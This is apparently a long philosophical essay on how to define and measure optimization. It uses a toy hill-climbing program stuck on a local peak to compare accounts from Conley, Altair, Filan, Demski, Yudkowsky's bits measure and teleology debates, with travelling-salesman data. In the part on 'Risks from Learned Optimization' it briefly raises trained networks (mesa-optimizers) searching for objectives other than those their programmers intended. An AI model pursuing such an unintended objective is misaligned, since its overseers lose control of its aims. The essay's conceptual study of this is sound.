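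| Steps left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number of steps left falls by one with every move. If we rank states by this number, with fewer steps being better, states 3 and 7 tie for best and the climber never gets stuck. We could order the states in the same way for a program that always moves to a worse neighbour until it can't.

Conley's full theorem also gives different values to resting places that small nudges cannot connect, but these values don't show which place is better. In the construction Franks sets out for reversible systems, a system with two attracting points gets a lower value at whichever point comes first in the list of attractors, and the dynamics don't determine the order of that list.

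However, Franks shows that if the motion preserves volume in the sense above, every state is chain recurrent, so Conley's function stays constant along every trajectory. This makes the remark about ergodic systems more precise for volume-preserving systems. In these systems, the average value of a continuous function over all states stays the same from step to step, so a function that never decreases along any trajectory can't increase along one either.

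But chain recurrence can also make a system look more repetitive than it is. Bernardi and colleagues describe a circle on which every point in one arc stays still and all the others move clockwise. A moving point approaches the near end of the arc and never returns to where it started. It is still chain recurrent, because many tiny jumps can carry it across the arc. If we require the *total* length of the jumps to be tiny, the point can't cross, and there is a function that strictly rises along every moving trajectory. So even more processes have an ordering to climb than Conley's theorem suggests.

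### Fixing the ordering, keeping it short, and testing it

In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), which he labels unfinished, Altair calls the triviality objection an extremely good question that needs an answer before anyone accepts his framework. He also says it causes no trouble in practice, because whoever measures optimization already has a goal in mind. People who worry about a dangerous optimizer are not worried about arbitrary orderings.

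Fixing the ordering in advance works for the stuck climber, since nobody can then appeal to the ordering by steps left. But it only lets us answer whether the process optimizes for the chosen ordering, not whether it is an optimizer in an absolute sense.

Altair also wants something more objective, and takes it from probability. A fair coin gives twenty heads in a row about once in a million tries. Suppose we start by giving a coin that always lands heads a prior probability of one in ten thousand, and a fair coin nearly all the rest. After twenty heads, the trick coin is about a hundred times as likely as the fair one. Any particular jumbled sequence is just as improbable on a fair coin, and we could imagine a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence. But there are about a million such rigged coins, and we should give each very little prior probability. Likewise, the hypothesis that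 a system was optimizing towards its final state gains support only if that state would have been a plausible target beforehand.

To make "plausible" precise, Altair uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. The binary digits of pi look random, but a short program prints them, so a coin that produced them would be suspicious too. Dingle and Hutter (2026) offer some support for this in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, where they argue that under certain circumstances the extremes of an optimization problem are more likely to have low complexity.

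Requiring a short description rules out most orderings made up after the fact, such as a long list of the states a gas passed through. It is much less effective at ruling out the ordering by steps left, because we can describe that ordering by describing the climbing program and adding "run it and count the steps". Whenever a process follows a simple rule, the ordering read off from the rule is nearly as simple. So we can't use description length to decide whether the climber on state 3 has failed to maximize the value or succeeded in halting. Another practical drawback is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

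Prediction is a better test here. Altair suggests checking whether a process continues to maximize the same function in other environments. Suppose we have seen only the run from state 1 to state 3, and we guess that the program moves to the neighbouring state with the higher value. We can then predict what it will do from every other state. Someone choosing at random between left, right and stay would have a 1 in 729 chance of getting all six interior states right. We can't use the ordering read off from that one run to predict what the program will do from state 5.

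We can also change the values. If state 4 rises from 3 to 8, the guess implies that a climber on state 3 will move there and halt. The ordering by steps left changes too, but we can't work out the new ordering without already knowing what the program will do, so it gives us no extra predictions. This test also shows what kind of optimizer the climber is. Assuming that it seeks the highest value anywhere gives the wrong end point for four of the eight starts, while assuming that it moves to the better neighbour until neither is better gives the right end point for all of them. This is the only reply that uses getting stuck as evidence about the process, although it needs more than one trajectory.

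### A ball rolling into a valley

Even with a sensible ordering, the definition counts some very dull processes as optimization. Dovetail acknowledges that most attempts to define optimization, including its own, will count any trajectory that starts in the basin of an attractor. People usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, which a ball rolling into a valley is not. Dovetail still accepts that attractors represent optimizers, and adds that the more interesting ones are agents.

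A real ball overshoots the bottom of the valley and rolls part of the way up the other side, so if lower is better, it alternates between optimizing and getting worse. If we rank its states by total energy instead, with less being better, the ball never gets worse, because its total energy, which counts motion as well as height, never increases. Friction gradually reduces that energy until the ball comes to rest and stops optimizing, even if there is a deeper valley over the next ridge.

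Counting the ball as an optimizer fits Altair's wider view. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he separates optimization, which only requires the state to go up an ordering, from agents, which have a utility function. Dovetail considers agents especially dangerous because, unlike the ball, they are "trying" to bring about the changes. This distinction seems reasonable. Excluding the ball would require a condition about surprise or inner workings, so the definition would no longer be about direction alone. But we learn very little about how much something can do by calling it an optimizer. Altair's toolbox draft partly addresses this by subtracting the average improvement over many starting states, so that a ball scores low for doing what any ball in that valley would do.

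## Defining an optimizer by how it searches

To exclude the ball in the valley, a definition has to depend on something other than direction. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its inner workings. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". The objective function is the rule that scores the possibilities.

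"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by how it searches because training a neural network might produce a network that runs a search of its own. The paper calls the training process the *base optimizer* and a network that searches a *mesa-optimizer*. It warns that such a network might search for something other than what its programmers intended, so it focuses more on what the network searches for than on how well the network has done so far.

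### A search that gets stuck

The definition requires a search for high scores, but the search doesn't have to find the highest one. Hubinger and colleagues count machine learning's training algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them according to some objective. This covers gradient descent, and the wording makes no exception for runs that never reach a minimum.

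They don't discuss hill-climbing programs, but the eight-state climber fits their definition easily. Its search space is the eight states, and its objective is the table of values in its memory. If it starts at state 1, it looks up the values of states 1 to 4 and halts on the best of them, state 3. This is still a search, although it is incomplete because the program never looks up the value of state 7.

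A program could behave exactly like the climber from every start while storing only a list of moves: from state 1 go to 2, from 2 go to 3, at 3 stay, from 4 go to 3, and so on. This program contains no values and compares nothing, so it isn't an optimizer under this definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm that a system physically implements rather than by its input-output behaviour.

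This definition also rules out orderings that people make up after the fact, because it uses the objective inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a brick arguably has a "behavioral objective", which might score whatever the brick does as 1 and anything else as 0, but their definition doesn't use that kind of objective. The climber's own table ranks state 7 above state 3, so we can say that the climber is an optimizer and that it has fallen short, without supplying a target or an ordering ourselves. Neither Flint's definition nor Altair's allows that.

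If an optimizer is defined by how it searches, a program that always finds the best answer may not count as one. For example, a program could minimise x² by solving 2x = 0 with algebra and printing 0, without trying any other number. It is hard to say what this program searched through.

### After the search has halted

Hubinger and colleagues describe an optimizer as a system that "is internally searching". Taken literally, the present tense means that a climber stops being an optimizer when it halts, whether on state 3 or on state 7. But they also say that being an optimizer is a property of a system's internal structure, and they apply the word to trained networks, which typically compute nothing between one input and the next. On this reading, a halted climber is still an optimizer as long as it still contains the program that would search. The second reading suits their purpose better,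 because being idle doesn't make a network safer if it would search for harmful plans on its next input.

The choice matters only if the program has stopped running. A climber that stays on state 3 but keeps checking its neighbours is still searching. Gradient descent that halves its distance from 0 forever is also still searching, so it is an optimizer at every moment on either reading.

### The bottle cap

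Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* makes the best-known argument for looking inside a system to decide whether it is an optimizer. Filan argues that a bottle's lid is just a rigid object, and that the optimizer was whoever designed it. His opponents hold that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Their definition implies that the lid optimizes for water in the bottle, because far more would escape without it.

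Filan admits that the example isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky's version of the definition can exclude the lid on the grounds that "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than "optimizer". But Filan is uncomfortable with that reply, because some systems fall short of the best result in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and he thinks they should still count as optimizers. The eight-state climber seems to be a small example, since one can tell from its code exactly which starting states lead to the lower peak.

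Filan's second example is his liver. It seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, even though he would die and stop earning money without it. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. And the liver is too complex to dismiss as a rigid object.

Comparing outcomes can also miss optimizers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose he is playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would then make his side more likely to win, but that doesn't mean he is trying to lose. One commenter replied that if he really wanted his side to win, failing to let Shin play was a shortcoming in his optimization.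 That may be true, but Filan would still be an optimizer.

A stuck climber can be in the same position. Suppose we add 5 to the values of states 5 to 8, making them 6, 10, 14 and 11. A climber that starts at state 1 still halts at state 3 with a value of 7, but the average value of a state picked at random is now 7.125. Picking at random now does better on average, although the climber runs the same search as before.

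Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to the details of the algorithm. He considers gradient ascent, the maximizing version of gradient descent, an optimization algorithm because he can tell that each iteration improves the objective a little. He doesn't offer this as a definition, and it would be too strict as one, because a badly chosen step size can make the process jump back and forth without improving. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that both avoids his counterexamples and refers to a system's mechanism.

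### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. In *selection*, the process can try any candidate, each candidate gets a score, and only the final output matters. In *control*, the process acts once in the world, and each step affects what it can do next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. For contrast, *Control vs Selection* describes finding the target with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back.

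Demski classes local search, including hill-climbing, as selection, although it looks like control because it moves one step at a time. He argues that all the options remain available throughout, and the algorithm only tries small changes to the last one it considered. He compares this to a controller inside the search that decides what to try next. On this view, the inner controller got stuck in the eight-state climber. The program could have looked up state 7 at any time, but its rule for choosing what to look up never led there. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill follows the same rule, but she is a control process, because she can't compare two summits without walking to both.

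Demski also counts gradient descent as selection, even the stochastic kind, which gets imperfect feedback. If we only want the final network, it doesn't matter if the first million steps achieve nothing. It would matter if a website trained its network while serving customers, because stochastic gradient descent can make performance much worse for a while before improving it. So the temporary drop in performance that simulated annealing needs to get off a low peak is harmless in selection but may do damage in control. Demski considered defining the distinction by whether such drops matter, but evolution was a counterexample, because he thinks it is obviously selection even though it runs live.

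One commenter on the post suggested that anything that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Another objected that a search may rely on a mistaken model of the world and so improve nothing outside the computer. The first replied that the claim probably holds if the search converges, because the program's own variables then move reliably towards a local minimum. A search stuck at a local minimum would then count as an optimizing system, but only if the target set includes that minimum.

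Failure is harder to classify for control, which Demski judges by effectiveness alone. Suppose a heat-seeking missile follows a decoy flare instead of an aircraft. It is stuck on a local maximum of heat, like the climber on state 3. If it steers by formula, without search, it is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether or not it hits the aircraft. It did badly by Demski's criterion, but most people would still say that it was aiming at the aircraft.

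### The cat at the mousehole

Philosophers argued about such cases long before anyone wrote about mesa-optimizers. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to describe purpose without referring to an object's internal structure. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because its movement isn't directed to any final condition.

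Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised that a machine with a goal can fail to reach it. They describe one that steers towards a moving light using *negative feedback*, which means that its remaining error controls its movement. If it overshoots badly, it turns back too hard, overshoots by more, and eventually misses. Gradient descent on x² also overshoots by more each time if the step size is 1.25, going from 1 to −1.5 and then to 2.25. But we couldn't tell from the machine's behaviour alone that it had missed its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues can say so only because they begin by stating what someone designed it to do.

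Later writers, including Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961, made the behavioural account more precise. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarizes their two conditions. A system is *plastic* if it achieves an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances on the way. These conditions are close to Flint's basin and perturbation clause, and they have the same difficulty with systems that don't reach the outcome.

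Israel Scheffler pressed this difficulty in 1959 and again in 1963. His argument, as Tugby presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. On the behavioural account, behaviour aims at an outcome only if behaviour of that kind has been seen to achieve it.
2. A cat may crouch at a mousehole in order to catch a mouse even if no mouse ever appears.
3. So behaviour can aim at an outcome that it doesn't achieve, and the account has to drop its requirement of success.
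4. Without that requirement, the crouching alone has to settle what the goal is, but it fits waiting for a bird as well as waiting for a mouse.
5. The cat is waiting for a mouse, not a bird.
6. So the behaviour that actually occurs doesn't settle what the goal is.

A defender might answer that other cats have caught mice this way. This reply helps with the cat but not with goals that nobody ever reaches. Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) gives the example of scientists who search for an element that doesn't exist.

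The same argument applies to the climber. Its moves from state 1 to state 3 fit the goal of reaching the highest state, the nearest peak, or state 3 in particular. It has failed at the first goal but achieved the other two.

### Replies to Scheffler

One way to save the behavioural account is to drop the requirement that a system reach its goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, reports that the account requires only that a system oscillate around its goal or approach it asymptotically. This weaker requirement includes the halving process but still excludes the climber on state 3, which isn't approaching state 7, and the cat with no mouse.

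The more ambitious reply appeals to what the system *would* do. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. Nagel sometimes wrote this way, as when he said the kidneys, muscles and skin would have responded differently if the blood had contained more or less water. But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and that doesn't make cream the goal of its crouching.

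With this reply, we can also miss a goal that the cat does have. Tugby imagines that whenever a mouse appears, the owner offers the cat salmon, which it prefers. The cat then wouldn't catch the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. We could add "if nothing gets in the way", but then we would have to say what counts as an obstacle. We can't list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes trivial, because it means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

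If we fill in the dip between states 3 and 7 so that the values rise all the way, the climber goes to state 7. It is reasonable to say that the dip was an obstacle and state 7 was the goal all along only if we already know that the goal is the highest state. If the goal is the nearest peak, the dip is not an obstacle.

This problem is worse when a system fails consistently. Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that systematically misses and so wounds its prey instead of killing it. Both what the bird does and what it would do suggest that wounding is its goal. Similarly, the stuck climber returns to state 3 after small pushes, which makes state 3 look like its goal. More generally, Bedau notes that a malfunctioning system may be plastic and persistent towards the wrong state.

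The third reply places the goal inside the system. *Teleology* attributes this view to Fred Adams, among others. For example, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature even if the room never gets warm. Hubinger and colleagues similarly require a represented objective, but they also require a search. Their version handles missing goals especially well, because a program can represent a scoring rule and search for higher scores even if no highest score exists, so it doesn't need to represent a best state.

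Critics object that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything, except in the sense that people can read its dial. Representing something that doesn't exist seems to require something like a mind. This objection is weaker against a program that looks up scores in a table, because we can point to the numbers and to the step that compares them without deciding whether the numbers mean anything to the program.

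Tugby himself suggests giving up the attempt to reduce goals to behaviour. He proposes that being directed at a goal may be a real disposition of a system, which explains how the system would behave and is not simply a pattern in that behaviour. A system could then have a goal and never reach it, but we would still need a way to find out which goal it has.

### What the search definition leaves out

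A rolling ball has no represented objective, so it isn't an optimizer under this definition. Excluding such cases without mentioning representation is hard, as Nagel's attempts show. He added a condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of each other. This excludes a marble in a bowl if gravity is the only variable, but Bedau gives the counterexample of a steel pendulum hung over a magnet. Gravity and magnetism independently bring the pendulum back to rest, yet it is no more goal-directed than it would be under gravity alone.

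This definition excludes the ball, but it also excludes many impressive systems, including guided missiles and plants. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments but, as Demski notes, have no apparent representation of a target. Read strictly, the definition also excludes natural selection, which doesn't store fitness scores and compare organisms by them. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless describe evolution as a base optimizer that produced human brains, though they call this only an evocative analogy. Excluding evolution also creates a problem for the bottle-cap argument. We can say that a human optimizer designed the cap, but if evolution isn't an optimizer, we can't say that an optimizer produced the liver.

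The word "explicitly" causes problems even for simple programs. Gradient descent on x² with a step size of 1/4 halves x at every step, so a programmer could simplify the code to halve x directly, without calculating the slope. The new program visits the same numbers but no longer contains the function or its slope, so the search definition no longer counts it as an optimizer.

Observers who can't look inside a program may be unable to tell whether it searches. The earlier test of raising state 4's value to 8 separates the program that stores a list of moves from the climber, because only the climber moves. But a longer list could include the right moves for every table of values that we try. For small programs like these, we can find out by reading the code, but a trained neural network is a large collection of numbers, and any search in it may be hard to recognize.

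Finding that a system searches might not settle whether it is safe, either. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger still called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". Demski thinks a system could steer powerfully in a harmful direction without any internal search.

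## Optimization power in bits, and processes stuck at a local maximum

A definition based on search excludes systems that get impressive results by other means. Yudkowsky's 2008 measure depends only on the results, so it applies to any system, whether or not it searches. It gives a number of bits rather than a yes or no, so a process that stops short of the best state can still score well.

### Counting the outcomes at least as good

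The measure needs a state ordering and a *base distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimization takes place. For a finite set of outcomes, Yudkowsky suggests counting them, which treats them as equally likely. We take the outcome the process achieved, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well or better.

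To measure optimization power, we have to count the better outcomes as well as the one reached. If a million states are equally likely, each has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, even the worst, so an outcome's own probability doesn't show how good it is.

These chances quickly become tiny. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of shuffling the letters of a book, which would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky therefore defines *optimization power* as minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance, measured in bits. One chance in two is 1 bit, one in four is 2 bits, and one in a million is about 20 bits. Each further bit halves the share of states that are at least as good. The logarithm also means that scores from unrelated systems can be added. A process that hits a one-in-four target in one system (2 bits) and a one-in-eight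 target in an unrelated one (3 bits) has hit a one-in-32 target overall (5 bits).

Here are the scores for the eight-state landscape:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| States at least as good | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bits | 0.19 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.42 |

State 3, where the climber gets stuck, is the second best of the eight states. Two of the eight, including state 3 itself, are at least as good, so it scores 2 bits. State 7, the best, scores 3 bits. The climber reaches each of these two peaks from half of its starting states, so it averages 2.5 bits. A state picked at random averages 1.09 bits.

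Yudkowsky sets no minimum score for an optimizer, but he does discuss an outcome that is not the best possible. In his earlier post *Optimization*, he says a Toyota Corolla is not optimal, because some possible designs are faster, safer and more fuel-efficient. He still calls it optimized, because only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would give a car as good. By the same reasoning, state 3 is slightly optimized, although one state is better.

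### What a run adds

The score is assigned to a state, so a program that starts on state 3 and never moves also gets 2 bits. Altair measures what a process has contributed by its *relative optimization*, which is the later state's score minus the earlier state's. If a share p of the states is at least as good as the earlier state, and a share q is at least as good as the later one, the relative optimization is log₂(p/q).

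The climber that starts at state 1 gains 0.49 bits on its first move and 1.32 on its second, or 1.81 in total. The program that stays on state 3 gains 0 bits.

The *rate of optimization* is the gain divided by the time taken. Altair's toolbox draft bases this on physical power, which is energy per unit of time. Once the climber halts, on either peak, its rate is 0. Its average rate since the start depends on when we measure it, and is 0.9 bits per step after two steps but 0.018 after a hundred.

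Relative optimization can also be negative. The simulated-annealing run that visits states 1 to 7 in order has scores of 0.19, 0.68, 2, 0.42, 0, 1 and 3. It loses 2 bits between states 3 and 5, then gains 3 by state 7. Whatever the route, the gains and losses add up to the last score minus the first, which is 2.81 bits here.

### A low peak among a million states

A larger example shows the difference between the two peaks more clearly. Suppose there are 2²⁰ states, all equally likely under the base distribution. No other state ranks as high as the global peak, so it scores 20 bits. Suppose also that 2¹⁵ states, including the local peak itself, rank at least as high as the local peak. That is one state in 32, so the local peak scores 5 bits.

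A climber that starts at the median state has 1 bit, because half of the states are at least as good. Climbing to the local peak gains it 4 more. Once stuck there, it gains nothing further but keeps its score of 5 bits. Another 15 bits are available, but more time won't help it get them.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the starting states lead to the global peak and the rest lead to the local one. The average score is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.15 bits. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argues that an optimizer's power should mean an average of this kind, because a single run may be lucky or unlucky. The same commenter noticed that if scores are added across runs, a machine that solves the same puzzle twice gets twice the score, which seems odd if the score is meant to describe the machine. An average per run avoids this problem.

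Yudkowsky also wants the score to help us detect optimizers, since a high-scoring outcome would be very surprising if nothing were optimizing. Another commenter objected that we should compare how probable the *actual* outcome is with and without an optimizer. If every optimizer we considered would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer, even though a random pick would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

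This objection matters a lot for stuck processes. Suppose we find a system on the local peak. If the only alternative to chance is a process that always finds the global peak, chance is the better explanation. But the climber above ends on this state in 99 per cent of runs, while a random pick lands there about once in a million. The evidence for the climber over chance is therefore about a million to one, far more than the 32 to one that 5 bits might suggest. So we can recognize a stuck process fairly easily if we know where it would get stuck, even when its score is low.

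### Comparing the climber with random search

How good 5 bits is depends partly on how well we could do by guessing. The simplest baseline is *random search*, which picks k states at random and keeps the best.

For one random pick from a large set of states, the share of states at least as good as the pick is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The negative natural logarithm of that share has an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that doesn't age. The best of k picks corresponds to the last of k bulbs to fail. The first failure comes after an average time of 1/k, the second after a further 1/(k − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for an average time of 1. These times add up to the harmonic number Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, so random search averages Hₖ / ln 2 bits.

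One pick therefore averages 1.44 bits, 18 picks average just over 5, and 100 picks average about 7.5. After the first few, doubling the number of picks adds roughly one bit.

If the climber looked up the values of 100 states before getting stuck at 5 bits, it did worse than chance. A set of 100 random picks has about a 96 per cent chance of including a state at least as good as the local peak. The eight-state climber also does worse than chance when it starts from state 1. It looks up four values and scores 2 bits, while the best of four random picks from the eight states averages 2.14 bits.

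But a stuck process can also do far better than chance. If the local peak were worth 15 bits, with only 32 states at least as good, random search would need about 18,000 picks on average to match it. A climber that reached the peak in 100 evaluations would have done very well, even though it was just as stuck.

The comparison also depends on whether the climber can start again. Suppose each climb takes 100 evaluations, and we run 200 climbs from random starts on the original landscape and keep the best result. The chance that at least one climb reaches the global peak is 87 per cent, so the average score is 18 bits. Random search with the same 20,000 evaluations averages only 15.1. Random search did better than a single climb, but restarts favor climbing because we keep only the best result, and a climb reaches the global peak once in a hundred times, compared with about once in a million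 for a random pick.

### One hill or many

The score depends on where a process ends up, not on the obstacles along the way. A commenter called David raised this in 2008, in the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*. He imagined two equally large landscapes, one with a single hill and one with many, where higher points rank higher. David thought that a process that finds the highest of many hills was intuitively more powerful than one that climbs a single hill. Yudkowsky's measure gives them the same score, because a random pick is equally unlikely to hit the highest point of either landscape.

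Yudkowsky replied that David was trying to measure effort, while he was only trying to measure the size of the target, not describe the structure of the space for a particular way of searching. One kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately, because different searchers have different neighbouring states. That seems right, since allowing the eight-state climber longer jumps removes its lower peak without changing the ordering.

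Yudkowsky also thought that David's view excluded too much. Someone had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers. If a problem needs no optimization once we have a simple method for it, then checkers needs none, and chess might need none for a sufficiently intelligent mind. Yudkowsky considered the checkers program the most powerful optimizer possible for that game from its usual starting position. He suggested a separate, more complicated notion of "impressiveness" to capture what David had in mind.

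David proposed keeping the ordering but defining power over a whole class of landscapes. A process that can only climb the nearest hill gets stuck in a mountain range, so its average score would be lower. We can do this without changing Yudkowsky's formula. If we give equal weight to a landscape with a single 20-bit peak and the one with two peaks, a process that always finds the highest point averages 20 bits, but the climber averages (20 + 5.15)/2, or about 12.6. This answers David's complaint quite well, but somebody has to choose the landscapes. One commenter suggested giving more weight to the simpler ones.

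Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's earlier post. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the slopes are misleading. Another reader suggested that we might convert hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg agreed, giving the example of listing all the points in order of desirability and pointing at the first. But making that list already requires solving the problem. Yudkowsky's measure uses such a list, so the dip between the two peaks has no effect on the score.

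Phil Goetz's example of an easy problem with a high score is getting as close as possible to the centre of a space with many dimensions. In a ball with d dimensions, halving the distance from the centre multiplies the volume of points at least as close by 1/2ᵈ. Halving the distance therefore scores 1 bit in one dimension and 1,000 bits in a thousand dimensions, although it is no harder. Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a "powerful mind" in any reasonable sense.

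Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power a process exerts in solving it, and how much intelligence it uses. Deep Blue, the chess computer, had to optimize every game it played, even though its programmers only had to press a button once they had built it. He would compare Deep Blue with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and its programmers with something like natural selection. I find this a convincing defence of bits as a measure of results. But Yudkowsky had introduced them "to quantify the power of a mind", and for that purpose Legg's objection still stands.

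### Counting the effort

Tim Tyler objected that the measure doesn't count trials, time or resources. Without them, he argued, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A program that checks all 2²⁰ states always finds the global peak and scores 20 bits, while the climber averages 5.15 bits after perhaps a ten-thousandth of the work. Tyler also wanted to count how many trials must happen one after another. This would count against the climber, which can't choose its next step until it has finished the last one, whereas random search can make all its picks at once.

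The argument resumed in 2012, in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*. A defender of the measure replied that the outcome already reflects the resources a system uses. A system that spends all its time calculating and never acts achieves nothing, so it gets no credit for the answer it would eventually have found. In our example, a program that has time to check only 100 states in random order scores about 7.5 bits, no better than random search.

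The critic answered that an exhaustive search would then get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years, so the metric would not be well defined. The defender accepted that an algorithm in the abstract has no single score, but said that a particular system does if we include its hardware and the power available to it. By then the critic had mostly dropped the point about resources, but still objected that the result describes one problem, not a general ability.

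I think the defender is right, but that means we can't rank a stuck process against another one without fixing a budget of evaluations. Without restarts, the climber scores 5 bits after 100 evaluations and still scores 5 after a million. Random search passes it early and keeps improving slowly, and an exhaustive search eventually reaches 20 bits. Showing these differences requires a curve of score against budget rather than a single number.

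Two problems can differ in difficulty even when a random guess is equally likely to solve either one. A commenter in the 2012 discussion compared simple subtraction with choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula has a required value. The two problems can be set up so that a random answer is equally likely to be right, but nobody knows a fast general method for the second. Yudkowsky had responded to a similar example in 2008, in which a program has to print ten million alternating binary digits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, more than writing a pleasant song of the same length would. He said the task seems easy because we see the pattern at once, but that it would be harder than the song if we could only try random strings and learn whether they passed.

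To account for effort, Yudkowsky suggested measuring a system's intelligence by dividing its optimization power by the resources it used, so that intelligence is efficient optimization. According to the summary in the rerun of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, his follow-up post, we could also divide by the optimization that had already gone into building the system.

Taken literally, the first version divides bits by evaluations, which gives strange results. The stuck climber gets 5 bits from 100 evaluations, or 0.05 bits per evaluation, and random search with 100 picks gets 0.075. But a single random pick gets 1.44 bits from one evaluation, so it scores higher than both, and higher than a climber that reached the global peak in 100 evaluations would (0.2). Dividing favours whatever stops soonest, because the first bits take so few evaluations to get. It seems better to compare a process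 with random search given the same number of evaluations, as above.

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* objected to dividing by resources for a different reason. The commenter argued that something is a resource only if we could have used it for another goal. Efficiency therefore matters only for intermediate goals, because an agent pursuing its ultimate goal has nothing else to save its resources for. On this view, a climber that is one tool among many might reasonably stop at 5 bits if the next bit would take a lot of resources, but a climber whose only purpose is to reach a high state would have no reason to stop there.

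### How good a stuck tour can be

We designed the example so that its local peak would be poor. The *travelling salesman problem*, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, offers evidence from a real search problem. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, compared many methods that improve a tour step by step.

The simplest method is *2-Opt*. It removes two links from the tour, which leaves two separate paths, and joins them the other way if that makes the tour shorter. When no such exchange shortens the tour, the tour is a local optimum. *3-Opt* replaces up to three links at a time, so it can escape from some tours where 2-Opt gets stuck. The Lin-Kernighan method varies the number of links it exchanges.

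For large problems nobody may know the best tour, so Johnson and McGeoch give each tour's excess over the Held-Karp bound, a length that no tour can beat. For cities scattered at random over a square, the best tour is only about 0.7 per cent longer than this bound. These are their averages for 1,000 such cities, from different kinds of starting tour:

| Starting tour | Excess at the start | After 2-Opt | After 3-Opt |
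|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2,150% | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.9% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Greedy | 17.6% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Clarke-Wright | 11.4% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

(Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest city not yet visited. Greedy keeps adding the shortest link still allowed. Clarke-Wright begins with separate trips from a central city and merges them where that saves most.)

A random tour is thus more than 22 times as long as the best one. From a random start, 2-Opt gets stuck about 7 per cent above the best, and from a greedy start about 4 per cent above it. Lin-Kernighan typically gets within 1 to 2 per cent. Rego, Gamboa and colleagues (2010), in *Traveling salesman problem heuristics*, still name methods derived from it as one of the two foremost families. The programs behind the table skip some unpromising exchanges to save time, so a few of their final tours may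 not be strictly stuck, but Johnson and McGeoch found that this made little difference to the length.

Clarke-Wright tours were the best starting tours, at 11.4 per cent, but surprisingly they led to the worst results. They got stuck at 8.5 per cent, while tours that started in random order ended up better. Johnson and McGeoch suggest that a starting tour needs enough defects for the method to exploit.

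We can estimate a score in bits from these lengths. With 1,000 cities there are 999!/2 different tours, so a unique best tour scores about 8,518 bits. If the square has sides of length 1, the 2-Opt tour from a random start is about 24.8 long. Averaged over random maps, the share of tours no longer than that is at most (2π)⁹⁹⁹ × 24.8¹⁹⁹⁸ / 1998!. This bound is the volume of all sequences of 999 steps in the plane whose lengths add up to 24.8 or less. It is about 1 in 2⁷¹⁰⁰, so the stuck tour typically scores at least 7,100 bits.

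2-Opt makes about 2,670 improving moves, gaining more than 2.6 bits per move on average. Random search would need about 2⁷¹⁰⁰ picks to do as well. This result is the opposite of the 5-bit climber's, and the difference comes from the landscape, as David and Legg said.

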